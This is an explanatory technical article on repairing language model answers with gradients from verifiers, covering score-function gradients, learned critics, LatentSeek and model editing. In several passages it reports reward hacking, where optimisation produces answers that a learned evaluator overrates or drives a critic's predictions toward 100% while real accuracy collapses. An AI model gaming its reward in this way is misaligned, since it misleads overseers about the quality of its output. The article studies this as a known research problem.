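# Gradient-Based Repair of Language Model Outputs from Verifier Feedback, and Its Side Effects

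## Verifiers, errors and the places a correction can be made

Gradient-based repair methods correct a language model's answer after a check has rejected it. They use the result of the check to calculate which small numerical changes inside the model would make an acceptable answer more likely, then apply those changes, leaving most or all of the model as it was.

Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that returns the median of a list, and the model writes one that sorts the list and returns the middle element. A test runs the function on [1, 2, 3, 4] and gets 3, but the right answer is 2.5. The function is wrong for most lists of even length. Retraining a model with billions of parameters to fix this one function makes no sense, and it might not correct the error anyway.

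### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the text so far, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, the token's hidden state, from the hidden states of the layer below. The arithmetic relies on weights, the billions of numbers that training settled and that normally stay fixed afterwards. A typical step is $h' = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the incoming vector and $W$ and $b$ hold weights. After the last layer every token in the vocabulary gets a score, its logit $\ell$, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

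$$p(v)=\frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produced the median function. Somewhere after the sorting step, the program drew a token that began a plain return statement instead of one that would have begun a check for even length.

A gradient gives, for each number in a computation, the rate at which a chosen result would change if that number changed slightly. Backpropagation calculates all these rates in one backward pass from the result. In ordinary training, the result is a loss, which measures how bad the output is, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The weights affect the output only through the hidden states, so the same pass also calculates gradients for the hidden states. A correction can therefore be made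 to either the weights or the hidden states.

### Exact and learned verifiers

A verifier is anything that judges an answer, and the reward is the number it assigns. Test suites, proof checkers and programs that compare an answer with a known solution are exact verifiers, which means they apply a fixed rule correctly. The rule may still be a poor stand-in for what people want. For example, the faulty median function would have passed a test suite containing only lists of odd length.

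For many tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fair, nobody can write a program to check the answer, so developers train a second model to score answers or ask the first model to grade itself. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that learned evaluators apply more broadly than executable checks but have their own biases, calibration errors and trouble with unfamiliar material. A method that optimises for a higher score will also produce answers that the evaluator overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

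Verifiers also differ in how much of the answer each verdict covers. An outcome reward gives the whole answer one score, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as 1 if the verifier finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores each step and adds up the scores, $\sum_t r_t$, where $r_t$ depends on the problem and the steps up to $t$. With an outcome reward, the median function gets a 0, which applies equally to the correct sorting line and the faulty return line. A process reward could lower the score of the return line alone.

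Finer verdicts are usually less reliable. The models that score steps are learned, and *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining step and outcome rewards, warns that they can be biased, miscalibrated and open to exploitation, whereas an outcome check is hard to cheat when the verifier is trustworthy. Coarse verdicts can also be inexact, however. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes learned models that score complete responses for correctness or human preference. Compiler errors are an exception among finer verdicts, since they come from an exact program and still point to a particular spot.

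### Three places for a correction

Changing weights and changing hidden states are more alike than they sound. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both into one formula. If the layer's step becomes $(W + m\,\Delta W)h + (b + m\,\Delta b)$, with $m$ setting the strength, then its output shifts by

$$\Delta h = m\,(\Delta W\,h + \Delta b).$$

Every intervention shifts a hidden state, but interventions differ in how they produce the shift and how many numbers are needed to specify it. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small matrix product $BA$ to add to them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $B$ and $A$ together contain $8{,}192r$ numbers, where $r$ is the chosen rank.

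| What changes | Shift in the hidden state | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| An added vector | $m\,\Delta b$ | 4,096 |
| LoRA with rank 8 | $m\,BA\,h$ | 65,536 |
| The layer's own weights | $m\,(\Delta W\,h + \Delta b)$ | about 16.8 million |

An added vector produces the same shift for every input, while the shift from a change to a weight matrix depends on the hidden state $h$. A weight change made for the median function will therefore also act on any other input whose hidden state points in a similar direction. Because of this overlap, a repair can carry over to related requests, but it can also disturb unrelated ones.

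The shortest-lived correction changes the hidden states for a single answer. The repair program treats some of the hidden-state vectors as free variables, called latents, and adjusts them while the weights stay fixed. *Seek in the Dark* (2025) does this with a reward-based gradient. The program discards the altered vectors when the answer is finished, so the next person to ask for a median function gets the same bug. Side effects are also limited to that answer, but they can make it worse. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of increasing $m$ in two open models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. The tendency towards the target behaviour rose and then levelled off. The models' ability to produce a coherent, relevant reply was best near $m = 0$ and fell as the push got stronger. The curves were similar for added vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes.

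Test-time training changes a model's weights for a single problem. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) describes this approach, though it trains on generated examples rather than verifier feedback. When the model is uncertain about a query, the system generates similar examples, trains a LoRA update on them, answers, and restores the original weights before the next query. The update affects everything the model does on that problem, including steps it would otherwise have got right, but it doesn't persist if the weights are restored correctly. Without the reset, updates accumulate, and an error from one problem carries over to the next.

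A patch permanently changes selected weights. It is the only one of these options that would remove the median bug for later users, and it is a form of model editing, the field that rewrites individual facts or behaviours in a trained model. *Neuron Patching* (2023) edits code models by altering a small number of neurons for each failure. Because the change applies to every later request, any ability that shares those weights is at risk. Niu and colleagues advise using the smallest update that works, and avoiding large persistent ones when the feedback is weak or there is no reliable way to undo them. That seems right, especially for repairs from learned verifiers, where a wrong verdict can become a permanent change.

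### Three tests of a repair

First, the repaired model should now write a median function that passes. The repair should also have generality, meaning that it holds when someone words the request differently or asks for something closely related, such as the median of a table column. Finally, it should have locality, meaning that the model's sorting functions, French and arithmetic stay as they were. Any change outside the target behaviour is called collateral change.

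There is a trade-off between generality and locality. A patch that acts on very few inputs may miss rephrased requests, but one that acts on many will also affect unrelated inputs. *Neuron Patching* measures generality and locality for code models as the change in accuracy on related and unrelated data, respectively.

A lasting repair must also survive later repairs. In *Beyond Update Counts*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) edited facts in small open models and separately scored immediate learning, later recall and locality, meaning whether other answers were left alone. In all six LoRA settings they selected, the model learned the new facts but failed on both recall and locality. ROME, an editing method that writes a fact into one layer, passed on learning and recall but failed on locality at all 13 settings. The thresholds were achievable, since a strong setting of MEMIT, a related editor,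 met them with 2.08 percentage points of damage against a tolerance of five. These experiments edited facts rather than repairing code from verifier feedback, so the numbers do not transfer, but they show that an edit can pass its first check and still fail later recall or damage other answers.

### Showing the model the message instead

The obvious response to the failed median test is to paste it into the prompt and ask again. This requires no gradients and no access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial model generally don't have. It also leaves the weights unchanged. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a continuum from volatile prompts, through temporary changes to hidden states, to fixed weights.

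It is not obvious that this procedure works. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) tested its parts separately using Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They gave two models hard competition problems, each paired with a failed proof, and varied what the prompt contained. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, a general model run with its extended reasoning switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specializes in proofs. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of four sampled proofs passed.

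| Prompt contents, besides the theorem and an instruction to prove it | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 45 | 34 |
| Notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and the model's own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and its compiler error | 40 | 12 |
| Notice and compiler error, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

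Showing Qwen its own failed proof roughly halved its successes relative to the bare notice, and DeepSeek-Prover's successes fell by more than that. Copying is the likely cause, though Li and Li note that they have not shown this. With the failed proof in the prompt, Qwen reproduced it exactly in 16.6% of samples and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. When the prompt instead showed a failed proof of another theorem, those rates fell to 0.6% and 1.6%.

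The compiler error helped Qwen recover, mostly on 50 problems where the failed proof used the obsolete syntax of Lean 3. It did not help DeepSeek-Prover, perhaps because that model's errors often concerned library names that had changed since its training. No form of feedback was reliably better than trying again. The highest count for Qwen, 47, came from prompts containing a compiler error from a different problem, which suggests that the counts were noisy. In longer runs of up to 64 attempts on eleven problems per model, Qwen's success rate was 44.5% when the failed proofs and errors were kept in the prompt and 62.8% with fresh attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. For DeepSeek-Prover the rates were 24.5% and 75.3%, a difference that chance could not explain.

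Hall and Eiers (2026) report a much better result in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given state, and used a logic solver to check each answer against the machine's safety requirements. The model had up to five chances to repair a rejected answer. Final accuracy was 55.4% with no feedback and 58.5% with a generic rejection. Listing the violated requirements raised it to 80.0%, and adding a counterexample, a machine state that obeyed the requirements but contradicted the answer, raised it to 98.5%.

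The headline figures of the two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks and the retry baselines differ. The dialysis answers were short sets of values for named variables, so a counterexample nearly identifies the wrong value, while a compiler error leaves most of a proof still to find. Hall and Eiers generated answers and repairs at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token, so retrying without feedback had little chance of producing anything new. In the Lean experiments each retry was a fresh random sample, which made retrying a much stronger baseline.

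Some repairs fail even when the feedback is exact and complete. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 models revise texts to meet requirements such as an exact word count. A program reported every remaining violation after each of up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger models did not always do better, as Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. Depending on the type of requirement, between 78.7% and 90.2% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft byte for byte. Deleting the earlier dialogue helped two of the models stop repeating drafts on word-count tasks, but raised their final success by only 10.8 and 5.0 percentage points.

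Written feedback may therefore already be enough for the strongest models on tasks this simple. The case for gradients is better where a model is given a correct message but fails to act on it. However, none of these experiments tried a gradient method. Given the Lean results, such a method would have to do better than fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute.

### Early gradient corrections to hidden states

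Gradient-based steering predates most of this work. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) steered text towards a chosen attribute, such as a positive tone. It used a separate model to score the attribute, then used the gradient of that score to update the language model's stored hidden states, typically three to ten times per generation step. A second gradient kept the text probable under the unmodified language model, an early safeguard against the loss of coherence that strong steering causes.

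*Reconsidering the Past* (Yoshida and Gimpel, 2021) drops the separate scorer. Its method, Hidden-State Optimization, reads a block of 10 to 25 tokens, computes the loss between the model's predictions and the tokens that actually came next, and updates the stored hidden states to reduce that loss, $\tilde h = h - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ the step size. The model then uses the corrected states when it predicts later tokens. The reported score uses the predictions made before each correction, so a correction can't improve the score on the tokens used to compute it.

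The gains were uneven: with eight worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews rose from 58.4% to 70.2%, but with four examples, its accuracy at sorting news stories fell from 77.8% to 77.2%. The method's clearer advantage was speed. On the sentiment task with eight worked examples, it took 6.6 seconds per example, while a comparison method that updated the weights and had to restore them each time took 30.6 seconds.

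Yoshida and Gimpel had an easy signal because the text already contained the correct next token and the loss changed smoothly with the hidden states. A failed unit test provides neither a correct token nor a smooth loss. It returns a 0 after the model has sampled the whole answer, and there is no gradient to backpropagate from that 0 into the model.

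## Turning a pass-or-fail verdict into a gradient

The failed median test gives no gradient because neither the choice of a token nor the test is smooth. If a program always picks the token with the highest logit, a small rise in the second-highest logit changes nothing until it becomes the highest. Then the chosen token changes, and the rest of the answer changes with it. The test isn't smooth either, because the function either returns 2.5 or it doesn't. As the numbers inside the model vary, the verdict therefore stays constant except for occasional jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

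A repair program can work around the verdict's lack of a usable gradient by averaging over many sampled answers, differentiating a learned prediction of the verdict, treating the tokens as continuous, or using a correct answer if it has one.

### Weighting sampled answers by their rewards

The verdict on one answer jumps, but the average verdict over all the answers a model might give does not. A slightly higher logit makes some answers slightly more likely, and the expected reward shifts slightly too. If $p(y)$ is the probability of a complete answer $y$ and $R(y)$ is its reward, then

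$$E[R]=\sum_y p(y)\,R(y).$$

Only $p$ depends on the model. The reward is a fixed label on each answer, so the gradient of the sum is $\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p(y)$. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, we can replace $\nabla p$ with $p\,\nabla\log p$:

$$\nabla E[R]=\sum_y p(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)=E\big[R\,\nabla\log p\big].$$

This is the score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so we can estimate it by sampling a few answers, running the verifier on each, and weighting each answer's log-probability gradient by its reward. The verifier doesn't need to be differentiable, so it could be a compiler, a proof checker or a person. We can compute this gradient for anything that affects the probabilities, including weights, LoRA matrices and hidden states. LatentSeek, the method in *Seek in the Dark*, applies it to hidden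 states.

To see what a single failure contributes, suppose that after the sorting line the model could write one of three tokens. The first begins a plain return statement and has probability 0.6, the second begins a print statement (0.3), and the third begins the check for even length (0.1). Only the third leads to a correct function. The program draws the first, the test fails, and the reward is −1. (With a reward of 0 for failure, the formula would give no update at all.)

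For the sampled token, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. For every other token's logit it is minus that token's probability. This gives $(0.4, -0.3, -0.1)$, and multiplying by the reward gives $(-0.4, 0.3, 0.1)$. After one step of size 1 on the logits, the probabilities are in the ratio

$$0.6\,e^{-0.4} : 0.3\,e^{0.3} : 0.1\,e^{0.1} \approx 0.402 : 0.405 : 0.111,$$

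or about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. The rejected token has lost 16 percentage points, but 14 of them have gone to the print statement, which is also wrong. The correct token has gained only 2.

A rejection doesn't indicate which token to choose instead. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) show that a rejection raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The most probable alternative therefore gains most, as *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) also proves. A second rejection can undo the first. If the program next draws the print statement and rejects it, another step gives 0.64, 0.24 and 0.13, which leaves the plain return statement more likely than it was at the start.

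Confident mistakes are even harder to correct. If the model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.99, a rejection lowers its logit by only 0.01. Although this hinders repair, Zhu and colleagues consider it an advantage in training because it protects ordinary grammar that happens to occur in wrong answers.

The formula works on average. With a reward of +1 for the third token and −1 for the others, the exact gradient on the three logits is $(-0.12, -0.06, 0.18)$, which favours the correct token. But an estimate from samples gets this right only if the samples include the correct token, which here is drawn once in ten times on average. A long answer may need many such choices to go right. As with any outcome reward, the update also penalises the correct sorting line.

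Estimates from a few samples therefore vary a great deal. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$E[b\,\nabla\log p]=b\,\nabla\sum_y p(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

In the example the average reward is −0.8. Subtracting it changes the weight on the wrong tokens to −0.2 and on the correct one to +1.8, and reduces the total variance of a one-sample estimate from 0.49 to 0.37. PPO, a common training method, uses a learned prediction of the reward as its baseline. GRPO, another widely used method, samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each one the weight $(r-\text{mean})/\text{std}$. If every sampled answer fails, each reward equals the mean and the gradient disappears, which is a problem for repair.

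Rejections can still be enough when the model is already close to a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, in one version using only rejected answers. That version's accuracy on the accompanying test set rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, nearly matching the 76.6% that PPO reached using both accepted and rejected answers. Training only on accepted answers raised accuracy to 74.1% but made the model's answers less varied, and the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 96.9% to 91.2%. With rejections alone, that share stayed at 96.9%. The starting model could already solve nearly every problem occasionally, so moving probability to its other likely answers should help. These results come from training on thousands of problems, where errors in single estimates average out, while a repair of one answer has far fewer samples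 to average.

### Differentiating a learned prediction of the verdict

A smooth estimate of the reward has a slope, so even one sample gives a direction for improvement. Differentiating the estimate through the computation that produced the sample gives a pathwise gradient. Han, Hu and Liu use this approach in CFRL, a training method they published in October 2026 in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*.

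CFRL works on ELF, an unusual language model that generates all its tokens together instead of one after another. ELF fills every position with random noise, then refines the noise, usually over 64 steps, into embeddings, which are vectors that stand for tokens. Only the final step converts the embeddings into text. Everything before that is continuous, so only the conversion and the test after it block the gradient.

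Han and colleagues get a gradient from the pass-or-fail verdict with a second network, the critic. It takes the partly refined embeddings and predicts the probability that the finished answer will pass. To train it, they let ELF finish many answers, ran an exact verifier on each, and paired the intermediate embeddings with the final verdicts, so no one had to label the intermediate steps.

Each refinement step has roughly the form

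$$z_{k+1}=\lambda_k z_k+\eta_k\,d_\theta(z_k)+\psi_k\,\epsilon_k,$$

where $z_k$ holds the current embeddings, $d_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the finished ones, $\epsilon_k$ is fresh noise, and the other symbols are fixed coefficients. The training program picks a step near the middle, holds $z_k$ and the noise fixed, and backpropagates from the critic's prediction $V$ into the weights $\theta$:

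$$\nabla_\theta V=\eta_k\,\nabla_z V\,\frac{\partial d_\theta(z_k)}{\partial\theta}.$$

The full method also includes the path through an earlier estimate that ELF feeds back into itself. The middle steps are most useful because the early steps are mostly noise and the answer is nearly settled by the end.

A score-function gradient for the same step multiplies the random noise $\epsilon_k$ by the verdict instead of using the critic's slope. A Countdown answer has 56 positions with 512 numbers each, refined over 63 noisy steps, so a single pass-or-fail verdict multiplies about 1.8 million random numbers. Most of them probably have little effect on the verdict, but each adds to the gradient's variance. A pathwise gradient is zero for any number that doesn't affect the critic's prediction.

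Han and colleagues compared score-function and pathwise gradients on Game24 before any reinforcement learning. They split the sampled answers in half and checked whether the two halves gave similar gradients. Even with 2,048 answers, ELF's score-function gradients agreed no better than a noise-only control, while the pathwise gradients agreed noticeably with 256 or more. A single update in the pathwise direction raised accuracy on unseen problems by about 4 percentage points, while one in the score-function direction changed it by no more than about 1 point.

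The best version of the critic predicts at each token position whether the *whole* answer will pass. All of these predictions are trained against the same overall verdict, so they don't identify which tokens are wrong. This version has an advantage because its gradient can differ from one position to the next, whereas a critic that first averages the features from all positions sends the same gradient back to each of them.

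The four test tasks are Countdown, Game24, Knights-and-Knaves and ordinary Sudoku, all of which have exact verifiers. In Countdown, the model must use arithmetic to reach a target from four or five numbers, and in Game24 it must make 24 from four numbers. In Knights-and-Knaves, it must work out which characters lie. The ELF model here has 105 million parameters, and GPT-2, a conventional model that writes one token at a time, has 124 million.

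| Accuracy (%) | Countdown | Sudoku | Knights-and-Knaves | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF after supervised training | 42.8 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 |
| ELF, then score-function training | 42.6 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 47.4 |
| ELF, then critic with one prediction | 47.4 | 64.1 | 76.5 | 51.2 |
| ELF, then critic with a prediction per token | 49.7 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-2 after supervised training | 45.1 | 0.8 | 92.7 | 28.0 |
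| GPT-2, then score-function training | 60.9 | 0.8 | 92.8 | 46.7 |

Per-token predictions gave the best ELF result on every task. The ranking was less consistent with a larger, 652-million-parameter ELF model, where the single-prediction critic did better on Sudoku (79.3% against 77.9%). Before measuring the gain on Knights and Knaves, Han and colleagues deliberately stopped supervised training early to leave room for improvement. Twice as many passes through the training data would have brought the model to 99.7% on that task.

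The GPT-2 rows are the most relevant to conventional language models. Score-function training raised GPT-2's accuracy by 15.8 points on Countdown and 18.7 on Game24, both more than CFRL's best gains on ELF. The problem with score-function gradients in ELF therefore seems to be largely its millions of continuous random choices. GPT-2 makes only one choice per token, and the verdict depends directly on those choices.

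CFRL updates the model's weights in post-training, over 1,000 to 1,500 rounds, rather than repairing single answers. The improved model then answers new problems. Han and colleagues also describe a method closer to repair, which uses the critic's gradient to adjust the embeddings of one answer while ELF is still generating it, but they use this only as an optional way to collect training examples.

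### Critics for a conventional model's hidden states

Conventional language models output a discrete token at each step, but their hidden states are continuous, and a verifier can take those states as input. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski et al., 2025) introduces one such verifier, LiLaVe, for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 5,000 answers per benchmark, each labelled only as right or wrong. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one from a set of competition problems, LiLaVe scored the correct one higher 88% of the time, compared with 79% for the language model's ratings of its own confidence. On simple linear equations, the figures were 93% and 61%.

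LiLaVe can't provide a useful gradient because it consists of decision trees, which compare numbers with thresholds, so its score is flat with jumps, just like a test result. Piotrowski and colleagues also tried smooth alternatives, including small neural networks, but these predicted correctness less well, though the search for good settings was limited. They used LiLaVe to choose between finished answers and to decide when the model should try to correct itself. Asking for a correction every time lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, while asking only after a low score raised it, clearly on two of the four test sets and slightly on the others.

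*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) instead uses a small neural network with about 2 million parameters. The network takes the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and scores the whole solution. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set, it chose among eight candidate solutions at least as well as a text-based verifier with 55 million parameters. One could in principle backpropagate through this network, but Li and Zhu used it only to rank solutions.

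RE-Control, an earlier method, does backpropagate through its critic. A small network $V$ predicts the final reward from the current hidden state $h$, and the program adds a correction $u$ that climbs the prediction while the model is writing:

$$u \leftarrow u+\alpha\,\nabla V(h+u).$$

*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) improved the critic's training by adding pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It typically used 100 of these small steps with $\alpha = 0.5$, and larger or more numerous steps lowered the reward. In 73.6% of cases on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5.1 preferred the corrected model's response to one that people had favoured, compared with 73.1% for RE-Control and 72.1% for choosing the best of several samples. The differences are small, and the rewards came from a learned model of human preferences, so these results don't show that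 the method can repair a failed proof or program. The critic also needs a lot of training data. RE-Control needed 349,000 prompts for one dataset, according to *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025).

Any of these critics can rank answers well and still give the wrong gradient. A critic learns which hidden states tend to accompany correct answers, but repair depends on what happens when a hidden state is pushed somewhere new. In CFRL, a critic whose predictions initially had a correlation of 0.93 with the true outcomes became useless when Han and colleagues stopped updating it during training. Game24 accuracy peaked at 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%, while the critic's predicted chance of success approached 100%. High ranking scores for LiLaVe or HSRM are therefore weak evidence that a gradient from a similar critic would help.

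### Treating tokens as continuous

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, backpropagate through a complete answer and a reward model that takes text as input. The model first writes a full draft, and the program stores the logits behind every token. It then treats these logits as free variables and adjusts them to reduce

$$L(y)=-\lambda\,r(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to problem $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that score counts. The second term penalises text that the language model itself finds improbable, which limits reward hacking.

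The remaining obstacle is that the reward model takes only definite tokens as input. ∇-Reasoner handles this with the straight-through estimator. On the forward pass, each position holds the single token with the highest logit. On the backward pass, the program calculates the gradient as if the position held a probability-weighted mixture of all tokens.

In the median example, suppose the reward model's slopes for the three tokens are −1, −1 and +1. The relaxed gradient on each logit is $p_v(g_v-\sum_u p_u g_u)$, where $g_v$ is the slope for token $v$. This gives $(-0.12, -0.06, 0.18)$, which raises the correct token's logit even though the model never sampled that token. These values equal the average that the score-function method would need many samples to estimate.

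The match is exact only because the example has one token and a reward that changes linearly. In a real answer, the slope describes the effect of mixing in a little of another token, and replacing the token entirely may have a quite different effect. ∇-Reasoner therefore uses the gradient only to propose a change. It draws a new first token from the adjusted logits, and if this differs from the original, the language model writes a new continuation. ∇-Reasoner keeps the new token only if the reward model gives the resulting answer a higher score. It then moves to the next token, skipping those where the language model is already confident or the gradient is small.

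The proposals do find higher rewards more often than chance. In ordinary sampling of eight answers, about 66% of candidates fail to beat the best score so far. With ∇-Reasoner the rejection rate was between 28.9% and 40.1%, depending on the model. But the reward model that judged these proposals also supplied the gradient, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't establish that the answers were more often correct. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, is a better guide:

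| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | One answer | Majority vote of 8 | Best of 8 by reward | ∇-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 43.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.2 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.6 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 55.8 |

Wang and colleagues report an improvement of more than 20% over generating a single answer, but the gain over choosing the best of eight is only 0.8 to 3.6 percentage points. A tree-search method called RAP came within 0.2 points of ∇-Reasoner on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, majority voting beat ∇-Reasoner with both Qwen models, by 5.0 and 2.5 points. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each gap amounts to about one problem.

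∇-Reasoner used up to 40.2% fewer model calls than the sampling baselines, but this count treats a pass over the entire answer and the generation of a single token as one call each. The two might take similar time on ideal parallel hardware, but the full pass requires far more arithmetic, and ∇-Reasoner also has to backpropagate through two large models.

This approach needs a differentiable reward model, so it can't use a unit test directly. The reward model must also share the language model's vocabulary so that its gradients correspond to the same tokens. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) also follows reward gradients in a continuous space, without the separately trained critic that RE-Control uses.

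### Using a known correct answer

If a correct answer $y^*$ is available, the problem becomes ordinary supervised learning. The loss is

$$L=-\sum_t\log p(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t}),$$

which adds up how improbable the model finds each correct token, given the problem and the correct tokens before it. It is smooth, requires no sampling, and gives a separate signal for every token. In the median example, the gradient step on the three logits is $(-0.6, -0.3, 0.9)$. One step of size 1 moves the probabilities to about 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31. The correct token has tripled its probability, whereas after the rejection it rose only from 0.10 to 0.12.

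A verifier rarely supplies such an answer. The median test, for example, contains the expected output, 2.5, but not the code that produces it. A person can write the correct function, a stronger model can generate it, or the program can keep sampling until an answer passes. Zhu and colleagues point out that reinforcing accepted samples closely resembles supervised fine-tuning.

Han and colleagues used this last source in an additional stage of CFRL. They sampled answers to 50,000 problems without reference solutions, fine-tuned ELF on the ones the verifier accepted, and repeated the process. Five rounds raised accuracy on Knights-and-Knaves from 79.8% to 99.1%, about the same as longer supervised training with reference solutions. On Countdown, four rounds raised accuracy from 24.3% to 45.6% when ELF used a faster 16-step process, but only from 50.5% to 51.4% with the usual 64 steps. A problem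 with no passing sample contributes nothing directly, so the method depends on the model already solving some of the problems.

For a single request, a program that has found a correct answer can return it without any training, so the supervised loss is mainly useful for lasting repairs. The loss is also biased toward one wording. There are many correct median functions, and training on one of them lowers the probability of the others wherever their next tokens differ.

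## Adjusting hidden states to fix one answer

LatentSeek, from *Seek in the Dark*, corrects a single answer by applying the score-function gradient to the final-layer vectors that the model turns into logits.

### Rewriting the opening of an answer

LatentSeek first lets the model answer normally. The program saves the final-layer vector behind each token and keeps the vectors for roughly the first fifth of the answer, which become the latents. The model then grades its own answer with a reward between −1 and 0. If the reward is below a threshold, the program starts a loop:

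1. It updates each latent with the reward-weighted gradient.
2. It converts each latent back into a token, normally the one with the highest logit.
3. It lets the model continue the answer from those tokens in the usual way.
4. It has the model grade the new answer, and stops if the reward passes the threshold or after about ten rounds.

The update for the latent at position $t$ is

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t+\eta\,R\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p(x_t\mid z_t),$$

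where $x_t$ is the token at that position, $R$ is the reward for the whole answer and $\eta$ is the step size. The formula treats the latents as independent, so each token's probability depends only on its own latent. In ordinary generation every token also depends on the ones before it. *Seek in the Dark* defends the assumption on the grounds that the optimisation would otherwise concentrate on the first token, since everything else follows from it. The drawback is that the gradient contains no information about how a token in the opening affects the rest of the answer.

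At the final layer the gradient is simple enough to write out. If the logit of token $v$ is $w_v\cdot z$, where $w_v$ is a fixed vector for that token, then

$$\nabla_z\log p(x)=w_x-\sum_v p(v)\,w_v.$$

A negative reward therefore moves the latent away from the vector of the token just used and towards the vectors of other likely tokens. The reward is never positive, so every update has this effect.

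The first fifth of the median function would be little more than the line that names it. Changing that part could fix the bug only if a different opening happened to lead the model to a different ending. Worked maths solutions suit the method better, because their opening lines often set out a plan. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, LatentSeek averaged 83.3% across five models when it changed the hidden states for the opening, and 78.2% when it started changing them 40% of the way into the answer.

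For comparison, the same models reached 73.4% with chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B account for about nine-tenths of the improvement, with gains of 28.4 and 16.4 percentage points. The other three models gained between 0.5 and 2.8 points.

Llama's starting accuracy was only 50.2%, which looks low for that model. Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Latent Steering*, and Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, all reran LatentSeek on it as a comparison for their own methods. Their results with a similar prompt, which asks for the final answer in a marked box, differ widely:

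| Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, boxed answers (%) | Chain-of-thought | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|
| *Seek in the Dark* | 50.2 | 78.5 |
| Ye and colleagues | 76.9 | 53.2 |
| Egbuna and colleagues | 54.0 | 54.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | 81.7 | 82.6 |

Only the original experiments found a large gain. Yu's team, which includes several of LatentSeek's developers, found a gain of less than one point. The exact prompts may explain some of the difference. LatentSeek did better with a prompt that asks for the answer in JSON. With that prompt, the first three papers in the table all report about 84% for LatentSeek, compared with 60% to 77% for chain-of-thought, while Yu's team found a gain of only 1.6 points.

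LatentSeek also garbles the opening of some answers. It picks each token there separately, so neighbouring tokens may not fit together, and Llama's revised answers often began with fragments such as "thecy" and "theella". One solution to a problem about two trains opened in near-nonsense and still reached the correct distance. *Seek in the Dark* takes this as a sign that the best reasoning path for a language model need not resemble human reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the model does the useful reasoning in the normal text that follows. Either way, a garbled opening would stop a program or formal proof from compiling.

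### What a perfect verifier adds

On GSM8K, the models graded their own answers correctly only about 83% of the time. *Seek in the Dark* therefore also includes runs with a perfect verifier, which compares the final answer with the known solution and returns 0 for a match and −1 for anything else. With this verifier, LatentSeek beat chain-of-thought by an average of 19.1 points across all settings. Its accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over both prompts, was 90.2%, compared with 80.2% with self-grading.

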